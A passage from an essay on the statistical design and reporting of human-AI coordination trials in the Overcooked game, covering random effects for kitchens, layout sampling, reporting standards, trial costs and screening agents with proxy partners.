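The terms with a 0 describe general differences between people and between kitchens. A skilled person has a high *u*₀, and an easy kitchen has a high *w*₀. The terms with a 1 describe how far the lead for a particular person or kitchen is from the average lead, so their standard deviations are the 30 and the 55 in the planning example. The term *v* is each agent's deviation from its method's average. If *v* has a standard deviation of about 14, the difference between one new agent and one old one has a standard deviation of about 20. The term ε is the remaining variation.

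If each person plays only one game with each agent, the model can't separate a person's lasting preference for one method (*u*₁) from luck in those games (ε). The simplest solution is to leave out *u*₁ so that ε includes both, which still gives the right uncertainty for the average lead.

Leaving out *w*₁ makes the standard error far too small. In the planning example, with 80 people, two layouts and six seeds, a simple paired t-test on the 80 individual leads would give a standard error of about 6, while the true value for kitchens in general is about 40. Zhang and colleagues and Jha and colleagues both used t-tests for their human scores. These tests have no term for layouts, so their p-values are evidence only about the two kitchens tested.

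An analysis can treat layouts as a random effect even if nobody drew them at random, although researchers sometimes object to this. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), a statistics paper about psychology experiments that show people words or pictures, argues that a random effect is appropriate because the researcher could have chosen other items and wants the result to hold for them too. That is a good reason to include the term even for hand-picked kitchens. It doesn't remove the bias from picking only the hardest ones, so how the layouts are drawn also matters.

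The model also can't make up for having too few layouts. With only two kitchens, the software may estimate the variation between layouts as zero and report an error that is too small. It is then more honest to treat the two kitchens as fixed and limit the claim to them.

A simple check on the model is to run an ordinary t-test on the 50 kitchens' average leads. In the largest trial in the table, this would give a standard error of about 8.2 instead of 9.2, because it treats kitchens that share agents as independent. If the two analyses disagree by much more than that, something is wrong with the model. Teams that prefer resampling need to redraw whole people, kitchens and agents. Simmons and colleagues warn that redrawing single games would make the resulting intervals several times too narrow.

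### Report the worst pairings, then retire the layouts

An overall average can hide complete failures, as can a chart with one bar per method and no measure of spread. The team therefore reports separate averages for every kitchen and every agent, and the share of games in which the pair delivered nothing. It can also report how many people scored lower with the agent than alone, although this count will be too low because people played the solo game first and improved with practice.

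The worst game is a poor measure because it depends heavily on luck. Suppose all 200 games with an agent had an expected score of 100 and varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 30. The lowest score would still be about 18 on average. To find out whether a low score reflects a bad pairing or just chance, the team can have the same person play with the agent again, or test the agent with new people in the same kitchen.

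Once the results are out, the team publishes the layouts and recordings so that others can check them. Those kitchens are then no longer held-out, so the next trial draws new ones by the same published procedure. If the "unseen" kitchens in a paper match those in an earlier one, the team skipped this step. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* likewise recommends that replications in psychology use new but comparable items as well as new people, and often more items than the original.

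### Where published guidance differs

Most recent guidance concerns a different kind of trial, in which some people get access to an AI system and others don't. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (August 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, noted that AI evaluation had no design or reporting standards for such studies and referred researchers to clinical rules such as CONSORT, a checklist for reporting trials. The 33 guidelines of 2026 partly fill this gap. They agree with the steps above on registration, a single main outcome, a defined population, baseline skill, hidden identities and frozen versions.

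For new claims about the effects of AI, they recommend a stricter threshold of p < .005 instead of p < .05, arguing that early false positives set bad precedents. This would raise the smallest lead that the largest trial in the planning table could detect from 26 points to 34. That loss of sensitivity is reasonable because, in this field, the team's own method nearly always wins.

But none of the 33 guidelines covers how many tasks to sample or how many times to train the system. The advice on sample size is to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. With two separate groups and the stricter threshold, that requires roughly 170 to 300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A team could follow this advice, test everyone in the same two kitchens and still learn almost nothing about other kitchens. The framework's authors also state that nobody has yet checked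 whether following it improves research.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, addresses the problem more directly. Its questions cover how researchers chose the number of runs, how they selected the test items, and whether their analysis wrongly assumes that clustered results are independent. But a team that first sees these questions while writing its report can no longer add layouts.

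The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested practical solutions, including shared libraries of standard tasks. Such libraries would make trials easier to compare, but developers could tune their agents to the published tasks. A library could avoid this problem and still keep trials comparable if it published its generator and some examples, but kept the kitchens for each trial secret until the agents were frozen.

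*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects much of this approach. It concludes, after piloting a protocol with volunteers, that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for studies of whether AI helps people with laboratory work. It argues that regulators don't currently need a single yes or no, and that a detailed description of how AI changes people's behaviour is more useful. This is good advice when sessions are so expensive that a study can include only a few people. It doesn't help a team that wants to claim one method is better than another, which requires estimating how much the result would change with other people and kitchens.

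### What a trial costs

Jha and colleagues give "the expense of human evaluations" as their reason for testing with people in only two kitchens. In a game like Overcooked, this reason is weak. Zhang and colleagues paid $11 per session, an average of $19.46 an hour. At that rate, 200 half-hour sessions cost

$$200 \times 0.5 \times \$19.46 = \$1{,}946$$

before the recruitment platform's fees. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* paid $7 plus a bonus of up to $3 for sessions of about 30 minutes, which would put the total between $1,400 and $2,000. Using 50 kitchens instead of two adds nothing to these payments. Jha and colleagues could have spread their 80 participants over 20 kitchens.

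Besides paying participants, researchers need ethical approval, a reliable web version of the game and staff to run it. Paired participants have to be online at the same time, so some will be paid to wait. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that tests with people are much slower than tests on a fixed data set, and propose shared platforms to spread the cost. Researchers could reuse a platform built for one sealed trial in later ones.

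Trials remain expensive when they need expert partners, use long tasks, or must be repeated for new models. Experts such as surgeons or pilots charge far more than crowd workers and are hard to recruit. At Zhang and colleagues' rate, 200 eight-hour days would cost about $31,000, compared with $160,000 at a hypothetical expert rate of $100 an hour. A result applies only to the frozen agents tested, so each new model needs another trial with new layouts. Teams can reduce this cost by testing several new models together. They can also include one old agent in every trial to show whether a change in scores comes from the models or from a different sample of people and kitchens.

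### Proxies first, people last

When sessions with people are expensive, a team can use artificial partners to narrow down the candidates and then test the finalists with people. Kulveit and colleagues recommend this kind of sequence. They want simulated people used for screening but not to replace real participants, whom they reserve mainly for systems close to deployment. Kang and colleagues tested with both human proxies and people, as did Zhang and colleagues.

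Screening with proxies is reasonable for removing clear failures, such as agents that deliver nothing with most partners, but risky for choosing between close rivals. In the *ZSC-Eval* comparison on Counter Circuit, keeping only the two methods that scored best with the human proxy would have eliminated HSP, which came first with people.

The proxies in common use also can't play in a newly drawn kitchen. Zhang and colleagues built theirs from the recordings that Carroll and colleagues published in 2019, with a separate model for each of the five original kitchens. Each model used for testing learned from five recorded games, or just three in Forced Coordination. Kang and colleagues also used the public recordings. The first stage of a sealed trial therefore needs partners that can play in new kitchens, such as scripted cooks or agents that another team has trained across many layouts.

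The team registers the screening rule with the rest of its plan, and runs the screening on layouts it won't use with people. It also tests one or two of the rejected agents with people. If they do as well as the finalists, the screening was unreliable, and the team may have discarded its best agent.
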